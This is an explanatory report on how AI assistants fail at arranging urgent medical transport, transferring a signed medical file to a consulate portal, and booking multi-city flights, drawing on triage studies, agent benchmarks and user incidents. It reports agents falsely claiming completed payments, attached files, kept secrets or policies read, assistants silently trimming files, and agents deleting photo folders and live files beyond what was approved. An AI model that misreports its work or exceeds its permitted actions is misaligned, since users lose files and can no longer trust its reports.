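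When an assistant doesn't mention an obstacle, the failure can be harder to detect than a false report of completion, because everything in the message may be true. Suppose the portal in case B rejects the 40-page file, so the assistant removes the last 10 pages, uploads the rest and writes "Uploaded at 16:40". If nothing had been uploaded, the user could find out by checking the portal. Here the same check shows a file with the right name and time.

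A model can report a known obstacle more easily than a silent failure because it has already encountered the obstacle. OpenAI found that adding instructions in Codex reduced the omissions. In PlanBench-XL, telling agents to keep looking after a wrong answer did little for most models. This difference may arise because mentioning an obstacle is much easier than finding a way around it. Users in the MANDATE survey also suggested instructions, and new instructions to the agent made up 36% of the longer-term remedies they proposed.

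Codex is mainly a tool for programmers, though, and the same instructions might work less well when an assistant books flights or fills in a consulate's form. thezvi also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did. If it reports more fully during tests, its reports to everyday users would omit more than OpenAI measured, but that is only a possibility.

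Better assistants won't necessarily make false reports easier to catch. Suppose an assistant completes a share p of its tasks and reports a share q of its failures as successes. The share of its "done" messages that are false is then (1 − p)q / (p + (1 − p)q). If it completes 80% of tasks, about what GPT-5.5 managed on the airline tests, and reports half of its failures as successes (a figure chosen only for illustration), one in nine "done" messages is false. A user will soon run into one and learn to check. If it completes 95% and still reports half of its failures as successes, only one in 39 is false. By the time a false message arrives about an emergency call that never connected or a cancelled return flight, the user may have read dozens of true ones and stopped checking.

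## How can an assistant fail at urgent medical transport?

The daughter in case A makes one request, but getting her father to hospital takes at least seven steps. Someone has to judge how urgent his breathlessness is, choose between the emergency number, a booked ambulance and a car, give his location, reach the dispatch centre that covers it, stay available for questions, confirm that a vehicle is coming, and act if it isn't.

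No published study seems to have tested an assistant on arranging an ambulance. Evidence on some of the steps comes from tests of medical advice, the rules of the US emergency phone system and drivers' complaints about a voice assistant. It shows where the task can fail, but not how often it would.

The harm done by a minute's delay depends on the illness, and cardiac arrest is the extreme case. Larsen, Eisenberg and colleagues (1993) estimated in *Predicting Survival From Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* that the chance of survival falls by about 5.5 percentage points for each minute without resuscitation, a defibrillator or advanced care. At that rate, a five-minute delay would lead to about 27 more deaths in every 100 arrests. The father's heart is still beating, so the figure doesn't apply to him yet, although severe breathlessness can end in an arrest. For emergencies in general, the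 US telecoms regulator, the FCC, found in *Location-Based Routing for Wireless 911 Calls* that one extra minute of response time increases mortality.

### How urgent is it?

Clinicians call the first judgement triage. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means recommending more urgent care.

The best-known test of a consumer product is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which a team at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Health the month before to give health guidance to the public. The team wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added measurements such as blood results. Three physicians decided how soon each of the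 60 cases needed care, on a four-level scale from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department". The team then ran every case under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced barriers to care, such as insurance.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), each time recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 responses covered only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, so the 52% mostly reflects that one scenario. In a supplementary test of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health did not under-triage in any of 128 responses.

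That patient was wheezing and had used his inhaler four times without relief. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health described his slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, then discounted it partly because he was "still speaking in full sentences". The father can also still talk, and a daughter who has just been on the phone to him may well tell the assistant so.

She may also pass on his opinion that it's nothing. In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels of urgency were both reasonable, 13.3% of recommendations shifted when family or friends made a reassuring remark, compared with 3.3% without one. Nearly all the shifted answers were still clinically acceptable, and the remarks had no significant effect in clear cases.

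Pulse, a magazine for British doctors, reported that OpenAI welcomed independent research but said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continually updates the model. The objection about typical use is partly fair, because the study's prompt required a single letter from A to D and told the model not to ask questions. A worried person would normally get a paragraph of advice and could reply to it.

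In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the Mount Sinai cases through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. It was 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter.

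Every free-text answer scored as a miss advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers depended on information the model had not yet been given, such as a blood sugar reading. A physician who reviewed some of the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient needed an emergency department. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that triage is a conversation, so a test that stops after one message can't measure it properly.

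That defence is fair for chatbots but weaker for an assistant that has to send a vehicle. "Be seen today, and go to the emergency department if it gets worse" is reasonable advice to someone who can act on it, but the assistant must turn it into one action. A tool call that requests a car or an ambulance is more like the single letter than the paragraph.

A model can also give opposite answers in the two formats. On a separate asthma case, written by language models under a physician's direction, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers and in none of the 25 answers where it had to pick a letter. On the Mount Sinai emergencies, having to pick a letter instead made the models more likely to choose emergency care. A model's written advice therefore doesn't reliably predict which vehicle it would order.

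Newer models seem to do better on breathing problems, although the tests aren't directly comparable. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 respiratory questions to three models in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. Respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. Fifty questions described patients who needed emergency care immediately. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The Mount Sinai researchers planned to test later versions of ChatGPT Health, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), but no retest seems to have appeared by early December.

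An assistant can't rely on its own confidence to catch these errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found 23 under-triaged emergencies in 415 trials, and the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23. Their reasoning often resembled that in the asthma answers. A chatbot recognised that someone was deteriorating badly but recommended less urgent care because the person wasn't actively suicidal or violent.

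A mistake at this step can waste more time than mistakes at all the other steps combined. If the assistant books a doctor's appointment for tomorrow, the father loses a day. A few extra questions might take two or three minutes if the daughter is looking at her phone.

### Ambulance or car?

An assistant that has a ride-hailing tool but cannot call an ambulance may treat "Get him to hospital" as an ordinary transport request and order a car, even if the patient needs an ambulance.

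An ambulance crew can give oxygen and start treatment at the door. A car driver can't, and may refuse to take someone who is struggling to breathe. If the assistant orders a car that is 25 minutes away and the driver refuses to take the father, he has lost 25 minutes and still has no ambulance. It could be worse for him if the driver accepts and his condition deteriorates on the way, because the driver can't treat him.

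Booking a private ambulance sounds safer but can cause a similar delay. The company may run only scheduled journeys, or may have no ambulance free for two hours. An assistant that searches the web for "ambulance" near the father's home could fill in such a company's booking form without noticing that it doesn't handle emergencies.

A car is sometimes quicker than an ambulance, for example if a neighbour can drive the patient to a hospital five minutes away. But the choice depends on how ill the patient is and where the nearest ambulance is. An emergency dispatcher can ask about the patient's condition and look up the ambulance's location, while the assistant probably can't do either well.

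If the assistant cannot reach emergency services, it helps most by telling the daughter so immediately. If it spent five minutes on the kind of fruitless search seen in PlanBench-XL, she would think during that time that someone was dealing with the emergency.

### Reaching the centre that covers the father

Suppose the father and daughter live in different US states. If the assistant calls 911, the US emergency number, from the daughter's phone, the call goes to a centre near her. The National 911 Program's *Frequently asked questions* says that, with few exceptions, 911 centres cannot transfer calls to another town, city or state. It advises calling the ten-digit number of the police where help is needed.

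Few people know how to reach the police in another state. NCT9-1-1's *Can You Call 9-1-1 For a Family Member Out of State?*, a guide from a regional 911 authority in Texas, describes a woman in Dallas who was on the phone to her aunt in Washington state when she heard breaking glass and a man shouting, then silence. She didn't know how to contact the police there. Most police departments and sheriff's offices have ten-digit numbers that their 911 call-takers also answer, so an out-of-state caller can reach them without going through an office switchboard.

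An assistant with web search might find the number faster than a frightened relative, perhaps in under a minute. But it might instead find the number for a records office that closed at five, or for the police in a different town with the same name. Each wrong number would waste another minute or two.

If the assistant calls the ten-digit number, it also has to say where the father is. Newer phones automatically send their location with calls and texts to 911, but not with calls to a ten-digit number, according to OUC, the agency that runs Washington DC's 911 centre. The assistant may have several addresses to choose from. The daughter's own is probably saved as the default, her father's contact card may show the house he sold last year, and today he may be at a friend's flat. A crew sent to the wrong address could lose 10 minutes or more before anyone discovers the mistake, and it would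 still have to travel to the right one.

Even local 911 calls sometimes reach the wrong centre and have to be transferred. Mobile networks have traditionally routed them by the location of the cell tower, which can be across a county border from the caller. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) requires mobile carriers to adopt technology that routes calls by the phone's own location instead. Intrado's *Location-based Routing*, a page from a company that sells such technology, cites an FCC estimate of 23 million misrouted calls a year, each delayed by about 40 seconds. Better routing doesn't help the daughter, though, because it sends her call more reliably to her own city.

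For that reason, a 911 call from the father's own phone, or from a neighbour standing next to him, avoids most of these problems.

### Staying available for questions

A 911 call continues after the caller gives an address. *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes six phases used in dispatcher training. The call-taker first collects the location, the patient's identity and the problem, then asks about conditions at the scene and sends help. The call-taker then handles updates as new details emerge, gives instructions such as how to perform CPR or stop bleeding, and ends the call once responders have taken over.

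An assistant could read out an address in the first phase as well as anyone. In the second, the dispatcher may ask whether the father's lips are blue, whether he has chest pain and whether the front door is unlocked, but the assistant knows only what the daughter typed. If it has to message her and wait, each answer might take 30 seconds or a minute instead of a few seconds. Worse, it might invent a plausible answer. It also can't carry out any instructions, because it isn't in the room.

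The dispatcher may also need to ring back, for example if the crew can't find the right entrance. An assistant that has marked its task as finished might not answer. If the call came from a shared company number, ringing it back might not reach anyone who knows about the father.

Li and colleagues' own experiment comes closest to testing an AI emergency caller, but it was a simulation meant mainly for training dispatchers. One AI agent played the caller and another the dispatcher, and four physicians assessed 100 simulated cases. The dispatcher contacted the right other services in 94% of cases and gave advice in 91%. These figures measure the dispatcher's performance rather than the caller's, and the caller had a prepared background story to draw on. The study's six kinds of caller include patients, bystanders, relatives and people who speak little of the dispatcher's language, but not software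 calling on behalf of a relative in another state.

### Calls that never connected

In September 2026, drivers complained that Gemini had failed to call 911 through Android Auto, Google's system for using a phone through a car's screen and controls. One Reddit user tried twice in a week to report an accident. Each time, Gemini said it was calling, but the user reported "No connection. No indication of failure", as quoted in AutoSpies' *Android Auto Update Fails At One Of The Most Basic Features*. Several others in the thread described the same problem.

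When one driver asked, Gemini answered that it couldn't place calls from Android Auto, according to the French edition of Tom's Guide. Another driver couldn't reach his wife, although the screen showed a call in progress.

These are users' accounts, and Google does not appear to have confirmed them. Nobody knows how many calls failed, or whether a weak signal or a faulty connection to the car caused some of them. Still, the accounts describe an assistant that failed silently at a critical moment, then gave something close to a false report of completion.

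These later complaints shouldn't be confused with a fault that Google confirmed in June. McNeal (2026), in *Gemini call bug on Android Auto leaves drivers staring at error messages*, reported that dozens of users couldn't make calls through Gemini and that some had gone back to the older Google Assistant. Android Authority's *Google issues quick fix for broken Android Auto phone calls* reported that Google acknowledged the problem a day later, and said that an updated app fixed it. The problem also affected calls from phones. In June, drivers saw the message "Something went wrong. Please try again", so they knew to call another way. The later complaints describe no error message, which suggests a different fault but doesn't prove one.

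Calling problems continued into October, when Diaz (2026) reported in *Closed foldables cause Android Auto calls to fail* that calls were failing when a folding phone was shut. Diaz added that Gemini might be responsible and that Google and Motorola were investigating.

A driver who hears silence after "Calling 911" will probably notice within half a minute, because he is waiting for a voice. A daughter who asks an assistant to call an ambulance for her father isn't listening to the call. If the assistant falsely writes "I've called an ambulance" and she believes it, she may not find out until her father rings to ask where it is. That could take ten minutes, or he might be too ill to ring.

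A completed call doesn't guarantee that a vehicle will come either. The dispatcher might have put the father in a queue, or ended the call believing that a relative would drive him. A crew might set out and then have to divert to a more urgent patient. To verify that help is coming, the assistant has to ask the dispatch centre what it has sent or ask the father whether anyone has arrived.

If the answer is no, the assistant has to start again promptly, which Gemini failed to do in OptionWorld even with a week left. The father may not have ten minutes, and an assistant that waits for a callback could delay him more than the original fault did.

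### Why general chatbots don't call 911

A former dispatcher, writing for the American policing site Police1, explains that general chatbots such as ChatGPT cannot call or text 911, or quietly alert a dispatch centre, even if they recognise an emergency. He gives four main reasons why they can't, although a phone call is technically simple.

A chat service often lacks a reliable address for the user, because an internet connection may run through a hotel or a private network in another country. To call emergency services for users worldwide, it would have to route each call to the right local centre. The dispatcher would need a way to ring back, but the user's account might have only a throwaway email address and no phone number. The software could also mistake a dark joke or a song lyric for a suicide note and send police to someone's home, as people already do deliberately by abusing 911.

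He was writing about chatbots, and the distinction matters less for an assistant that controls the user's own phone. The phone has a number and a location and can call 911, as the Android Auto case shows. False alarms are still a concern, and the patient may be somewhere other than where the phone is.

The Police1 article also proposes ways to connect the two. Users could create a safety profile with a verified phone number, home address and emergency contacts, which the assistant would pass on with their consent. Chat services could show a one-tap 911 button and help the user prepare what to say. Both seem sensible for someone who is ill at home, but in case A the profile would contain the daughter's address and the button would reach her local centre. The daughter would benefit more from another proposal, in which the assistant passes the conversation to a trained human who decides whether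 to call 911 in the right place. The dispatcher had suicidal users and crisis counsellors in mind, but a comparable service for a breathless father would need medical staff around the clock.

### Needless emergency calls

A cautious developer might make the assistant call an ambulance in every uncertain case. Chatbots already tend to overestimate urgency in many tests. Of the 786 wrong answers that Weilnhammer and colleagues recorded in psychiatric cases, 763 were more urgent than necessary.

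*Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, a study of everyday medical advice, found the same tendency in 88% of errors. With an ordinary prompt, the models identified only 13.4% of the cases that people could safely treat at home. A prompt modelled on how experienced people make decisions raised this to 29.8%, but the models then missed 2% of emergencies, up from none. The test had only two emergency cases, so the 2% is very rough, but it illustrates the trade-off developers face.

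ChatGPT Health over-triaged 64.8% of non-urgent cases in the Mount Sinai test. Most of these errors raised the recommendation by one level, to a scheduled doctor's visit, and none sent a patient to an emergency department. They still wasted resources, but far less than a needless ambulance would. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) incorrectly reported that ChatGPT Health had told these patients to seek immediate care.

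For one father, calling an ambulance is the easy choice, because he may die without one he needs, and an unnecessary one causes only embarrassment and perhaps a bill. But needless calls add up across millions of users. According to Mount Sinai, OpenAI has reported that about 40 million people a day seek health information from its tool. If one in 1,000 of them ended up with a needless emergency call, dispatchers would receive 40,000 extra calls a day, and some callers with real emergencies would wait longer.

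An assistant may also raise an alarm because it mistakes a user's silence for an emergency. In October 2026, an AI researcher who had been unwell went to bed without telling the two agents running on their laptop. Over six hours, the agents sent more than 60 messages, searched the files for an address and emergency contacts, and looked for a way to reach emergency services, according to The Tribune's *‘60 messages in 6 hours’*. The agents had no calling tool, but the researcher has since given them one.

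This is one person's account on social media, but the same problem applies to the father. If he doesn't answer his phone, he may have collapsed or he may be in the shower, and an assistant that sees only an unanswered call can't tell which. A neighbour with a key could check on him, which would help more than another 60 messages.

Dispatch centres are also adopting AI for non-emergency calls, training and summaries of what callers say, according to Police1. In August, New Orleans became the first US city to send 911 callers to an AI bot, according to CBN News' *Major US City Becomes First in Country to Hand 911 Calls Over* (2026). An assistant's call could therefore be answered by another AI, and neither would be able to see the patient.

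The 25 emergency clinicians interviewed for *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) worried about reliability, the law and privacy, and about losing the shared picture of events that lets a crew work together. Their concern has a precedent. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026), an observational study of a specialist ambulance team in Wales, describes an earlier algorithm that performed impressively on paper but did not improve dispatchers' decisions when an ambulance service used it.

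### Booked patient transport

Many people who need help getting to hospital aren't having an emergency. Suppose the father recovers and has to see a lung specialist next Thursday, and he now uses a wheelchair and carries oxygen. An assistant has days instead of minutes to plan the trip, and no dispatcher is involved, but there is much more to arrange.

The vehicle has to suit the patient. "Uses a wheelchair" may mean that he can move to a car seat with some help, or that he has to stay in the wheelchair, in which case the vehicle needs a ramp and straps. If the assistant books an ordinary car, nobody may notice the mistake until the driver arrives. His oxygen has to last for the journey there, the wait and the journey home, with some to spare for traffic, and the transport company has to allow it on board. If he needs an escort, the booking has to include a second seat.

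His insurer may have to approve the trip first. An assistant that submits the form could easily mistake the reply "request received" for approval, and the transport company might then cancel on the morning of the trip or send a bill. The booking also has to match the clinic's records. If the clinic moves the appointment from ten to two, the vehicle will still come at nine unless someone tells the transport company. If the doctor is running late, a return vehicle booked for a fixed time may leave without him.

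Any of these mistakes could make him miss the appointment, and he might wait weeks for the next one. But ringing the company, the insurer and the clinic the day before can catch most of them in time to fix them. Waiting an extra hour on Monday for the daughter's approval also does little harm, because it won't affect Thursday's appointment.

The two tasks can turn into each other. If the father becomes badly short of breath on Thursday morning, the booked vehicle is the wrong one, even if every detail of the booking is correct. An assistant that still has "transport to hospital, 9:00" on its list may tell the daughter that everything is arranged, or spend minutes asking the company to come earlier.

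## How can a document go wrong between two platforms?

The consulate in case B wants one file, which the user already has. The assistant has to find it in the chat app, choose the right version, save it in a form the portal accepts, attach it to the right application and confirm before 17:00 that it has arrived. A mistake at almost any of these steps still leaves a file that looks fine, so the assistant can continue without noticing the mistake.

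### Finding the right version

A chat may hold several versions of the same report, such as the clinic's unsigned draft from Monday, the signed scan from Wednesday and a separate photo of the signature page. An assistant that picks the newest file will send the draft if someone forwarded it again this morning. File names are unreliable too, since "report_final.pdf" may date from before the doctor signed. The assistant has to open each file and check for the signature, the date and all 40 pages.

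The assistant then has to remember its choice while it works in another app, and phone assistants often fail at this kind of task. *Benchmarking General Mobile Assistants in Challenging Real-World Scenarios* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 tasks on a simulated Android phone. The best model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, completed 93% of the single-step tasks but only 53% of those that required carrying information from one app to another. No model completed more than 20% of the hardest tasks, which spread vague requirements across four to seven apps.

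The agents worked from screenshots, and the standard setup kept only the latest two. By the time the portal's upload window is open, an assistant with this setup can no longer see the chat and has to rely on its earlier reasoning. When the researchers deleted that reasoning from one model's history, its subtask completion rate in cross-app tasks fell from 52% to 43%. An upload window usually shows little more than file names, so an assistant that has no record of which file was signed may have to guess.

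A later benchmark, *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), includes 12 tasks that resemble case B more closely. The agent creates or edits a file on an Android phone, moves it to a desktop computer, builds a document there and sends results back to the phone. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 10 of the 12 tasks, matching the human success rate of 83%. GPT-6 Astra completed seven and Gemini 4 Argon six. With so few tasks, the ranking could easily change. Both devices also appeared on one screen, which may have made the transfers easier.

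The type of phone could affect success more than the transfer does. On tasks confined to one device, Opus 5.5 succeeded 81% of the time on Android but only 42% on an iPhone, where people succeeded 75% of the time. *WindowsWorld* (April 2026) found success rates below 21% on tasks across several desktop applications, but it used different tasks and models, so comparing the two benchmarks can't show how fast agents are improving.

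### Converting the file

Suppose the portal accepts only PDFs of up to 10 MB, and the signed file is a 60 MB scan. The assistant can compress it, which may make small print unreadable, or split it, which may leave the second half unsent if the portal takes only one attachment.

Compression can also destroy a digital signature, which is a code stored in the file that lets software detect whether anyone has changed the contents since the doctor signed. Exporting the PDF again usually removes or invalidates this code but leaves the picture of the doctor's name. The new file has 40 pages and looks signed, but the consulate's software may report no valid signature. If the doctor signed on paper, the signature is part of the scanned image and survives as long as the page stays legible.

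The risk of altered text depends largely on whether an ordinary program or a language model converts the document. A model that reads the pages and writes them out again can change a dose or a date, whereas an export function copies the text mechanically.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this kind of damage in real documents from 52 fields, including accounting and crystallography. A model edited a document and then, in a fresh session, tried to undo the edit. For example, it split a ledger into separate files by expense type, then merged them again. A perfect model would restore the original. The researchers chained 10 of these round trips, making 20 edits, and scored how much of the content survived. Each field had its own scoring program, so changing 200 g of butter to 800 g in a recipe lowered the score but reordering the ingredients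 did not.

The three strongest of the 19 models lost a quarter of the content on average. The last column below gives the share of runs in which the first round trip alone caused a loss of at least 10 percentage points.

| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large loss in the first 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 13.7% |
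| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 13.9% |

Case B needs only one conversion, so the last column is more relevant than the loss after 20 edits. Large losses in a few round trips caused about 80% of the total damage, while many other round trips left the document almost intact. Several good conversions therefore give a user little assurance about the next one. The strongest models also tended to alter content instead of deleting it, which a user can't detect by counting pages.

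Longer documents were damaged more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents with about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) but only 60% of those with 10,000. A dense 40-page medical file could be even longer.

These figures probably overstate the danger with a current assistant. The models are several generations old, and GPT-5.4 already did far better than GPT-4o, which preserved only 14.7% after 20 edits. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and argues that commercial products can reduce the damage with extra checks and specialised tools. In the original study, however, four models did about six points worse with basic tools for reading, writing and running code.

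*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test of Word editing, set 642 tasks, such as making a particular word bold or adding a labelled chart. Claude Code with Opus 5 completed 87.1% correctly, compared with an average of 82.8% for three people, and its lead was larger when a task combined several edits. A good assistant may be more careful in Word than a user in a hurry, but the other seven agents scored between 44.5% and 66.7%.

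Some agents damage Word files when editing them. A Word file is a compressed archive, and *WordInferBench* (2026) describes agents that unpacked it, changed the text inside and repacked it. Even when the change is correct, Word may reject the resulting file or silently discard the edit. A portal that checks only the size and the ".docx" extension would still accept the file.

A file that opens normally can still be wrong. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, asked three products, including OpenAI's Codex, to update linked spreadsheets, presentations and documents. On the 50 hardest tasks, the products delivered a complete set of valid files in 145 of 150 attempts, but no attempt met every requirement. That standard was very strict, and average scores of 44 to 51 out of 100 suggest much of the work was partly right.

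The individual mistakes are more informative than the zero. In one document, an agent correctly changed a deadline to 30 days after acceptance but dropped the requirement that the invoice be compliant. In eight of the easy tasks, Codex made the requested edit but also unhid a worksheet. In a medical file, the same kind of mistake could expose a doctor's private comment. For case B, the assistant should therefore download the original, convert it only if necessary and with an ordinary PDF program, and never let the model retype the contents.

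### What different checks prove

A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from every byte of a file. With a modern method such as SHA-256, two files that differ by even one byte will practically never have the same checksum. If the checksums of the copies on the user's phone and laptop match, nothing was lost in the transfer.

Matching checksums don't show that either copy is the right version, because two copies of an outdated draft also match. Checksums also can't verify a converted document. A Word file and a PDF made from it have different bytes and therefore different checksums, even if every word is the same, so the assistant has to compare the contents.

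| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matching checksums | Two copies are identical byte for byte | Both copies are an old draft |
| Page count | The new file still has 40 pages | A page is blank or unreadable |
| Validation of a digital signature | The signed contents have not changed | The doctor signed the wrong version |
| Comparison of key fields | The name, birth date, passport number and dates match | An error elsewhere, such as in a dose |
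| Portal receipt | The portal registered a submission | The submission contains the wrong file |
| File opened from the application's page | The right file is in that record | The officer needs a different document |

Ordinary software can do several of these checks better than a language model. It counts pages and validates signatures the same way every time, while a model checking its own work may repeat its mistake. Scans are harder to check because they are images, so a program or model must first convert them to text, which can introduce errors.

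### Sending it to the right place

When a medical record exceeds a size limit, an assistant may upload it to cloud storage and send the consulate a link. The link opens for the user, who is signed in, but the consular officer sees a request for permission. Testing the link in a signed-out browser would reveal the problem. Removing the permission requirement would let the officer open the file, but it would also expose the record to anyone else who obtains the link.

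The portal may also list several applications under one account, perhaps the user's, a spouse's and one from last year. If the assistant attaches the file to the wrong one, the portal still accepts the upload and issues a receipt, but the officer handling the user's case won't find the file.

If the portal stops responding at 16:50, the assistant might email the file instead and guess the address. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) describes tests by the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes, public bodies that evaluate AI models. In a few runs, agents made up an address for someone at a fictional company instead of looking it up, and one wrong domain appeared six times. On the real internet, such a domain could belong to a stranger.

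The institutes tested what agents would leak when no attacker was trying to trick them. They designed 12 routine tasks, including welcoming new employees, handling refunds and writing public help pages. The agents could use tools such as email, files and databases, and another language model played the user. Each institute built its own test environment and ran three unnamed models 10 times on every task, for 720 runs in total. A model then graded each run on whether the agent did the job correctly and whether it handled the data safely.

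Agents met every requirement of both kinds in 15% to 58% of runs, depending on the model, task set and environment. They usually recognised obvious secrets such as passwords. They did worse when a pushy customer demanded confidential supplier details, or when they turned internal records into public pages and left customers' information in. Some also emailed a customer's private access tokens to a colleague.

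Agents that completed a task correctly could still mishandle the data. On the supplier task in Singapore's environment, two of the three models met every requirement for correctness, but neither handled the data fully safely in any run. An assistant in case B could likewise produce a perfect PDF and send it to the wrong person. The obvious sensitivity of a medical file may help, but the agents often had difficulty judging who should receive the information.

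### Uploaded but not submitted

Many portals separate uploading a file from submitting an application. Even after the assistant sees the progress bar reach 100% and the file's name appear on the page, the application may remain a draft until someone ticks a declaration and presses "Submit" on the next screen. Shen and colleagues list two common errors of this kind in OS-Omni: skipped confirmation steps and changes that look complete on screen but were never saved.

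An agent can miss a step and then falsely report that the task is complete, as happened in one of the institutes' tests. While booking a flight, the agent clicked "Pay", did not check the next page and wrote that it could see a message confirming the payment, although the browser still showed the payment form. It later claimed to see the reservation details, added two flights to the user's calendar and reported that the booking was complete.

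In another run, the agent emailed a new employee that the staff handbook was attached, although it had attached nothing and had noted earlier that it couldn't read the file and wouldn't be able to attach it. A third agent revealed internal risk flags to a customer, then reported that it had kept them secret. Baek and colleagues give these examples but no overall rate, so it is unknown how often the agents misreported what they had done.

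Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier round of tests that found the same problem with a different set of models. One agent got an error when it tried to open a data-sharing policy, but said it had read it. The agent then followed a policy it had made up. Similarly, if the portal's page of file requirements failed to load, an assistant could make up a size limit and shrink a file unnecessarily.

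The best check in case B is to reload the portal, open the user's application, read its status, and open the attached file from there. A reference number helps if the user later has to dispute what happened, but it may belong to an application with no attachment. If the portal doesn't let applicants reopen their files, someone has to ask the consulate whether it received the file.

That takes time, so an upload at 16:58 is risky even if everything works. The portal may record when the upload finishes rather than when it starts, and may use the time zone of the consulate's home country.

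### Losing the original

An assistant can also delete the user's own copy. Nick Davidov, a San Francisco venture capitalist, asked Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, to organise his wife's computer. It asked to delete temporary Office files, and he agreed. According to his post on X, quoted in The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, the agent then "tried renaming and accidentally deleted" a folder with 15 years of family photos.

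The agent had deleted the photos through the command line, so they weren't in the computer's trash. Apple's iCloud service had already copied the new folder structure, so the photos were missing from the online copy too. His wife had no separate backup, and recovery software found nothing. Apple then directed him to a feature that keeps deleted iCloud files for 30 days, and he began restoring tens of thousands of them.

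This is Davidov's own account, and it doesn't establish why the agent deleted the folder. It does show that a synchronised copy is a poor backup, because it can repeat a deletion within moments. Davidov had approved deleting only temporary files, but that limit didn't protect the photos. In case B, an assistant that tidies up the chat before anyone has opened the consulate's copy could destroy the only signed version.

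Something that looks like a copy may also be a link to the original. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a software developer who told an AI coding agent to work on copies and leave the live files alone. The test area contained 614 items that looked like ordinary folders but linked to the live files. When the agent cleaned up, it followed those links and deleted 48,218 originals in under two minutes.

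## How can an international booking across several cities go wrong?

The two travellers in case C need three flights, each from a different seller. Suppose the first flight leaves Chicago at 18:00 on Thursday 4 March and lands in London at about 08:00 on Friday. The flight to Istanbul leaves at 11:30, and the one to Delhi leaves that evening. Even if each ticket is correct, it can be impossible to take all three flights as booked.

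### Dates, airports and names

An assistant that uses 4 March as the travel date in all three searches will buy a flight that leaves London that morning, before the travellers have left Chicago. An assistant can also get the date wrong for flights just after midnight. Someone who wants to leave Istanbul "on Friday night" needs a ticket dated Saturday if the plane takes off at 00:20.

Airlines show local times, so the assistant can copy them without converting them. It is more likely to make a mistake when it adds the flights to a calendar set to Chicago time. London is usually six hours ahead of Chicago, but only five for two or three weeks in March, because the United States moves its clocks forward before Britain does.

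An assistant may also fail to look up a date it needs. The Business Times' *Last to board* describes a test of Tara, the assistant of the Indian travel agency Ixigo. The reporter wanted to attend the first two days of a conference in Mumbai, and Tara offered flights a week too early. Ixigo's co-founder agreed that Tara should have found the conference dates, but it couldn't because the company had limited which sources it could search, to keep it from doing things it wasn't meant to do.

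City names are ambiguous too. London has several airports, and Istanbul has two large ones on opposite sides of the Bosphorus. A flight into Heathrow and a flight out of Gatwick both match a search for "London", but the travellers would have to cross the edge of the city between them. Airport codes can cause bigger mistakes. The travel magazine AFAR warns of an assistant booking LAN (Lansing, Michigan) instead of LAX (Los Angeles).

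The assistant has to enter each passenger's name as it appears in the passport, but it may have only a contact card for "Liz" or an old surname from an airline account. If it fills in both passengers' details from the account holder's profile, it may enter the account holder's date of birth for the second passenger.

Airlines sometimes charge heavily to correct a name. New EU rules let passengers fix such errors free of charge up to 48 hours before the journey, according to the European Parliament's *Air passenger rights* (2026). The law firm Mamo TCV expects the rules to take effect in August 2027 (*Strengthening EU air passenger rights*). Even then they won't help in case C, because none of the four cities is in the EU. The rules cover only flights that leave the EU and flights into it on EU airlines, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes landmark agreement on revised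 air passenger rights* (2026). An assistant that searches for "free name correction" could easily find these rules and apply them to the wrong trip.

### Entry rules for each traveller

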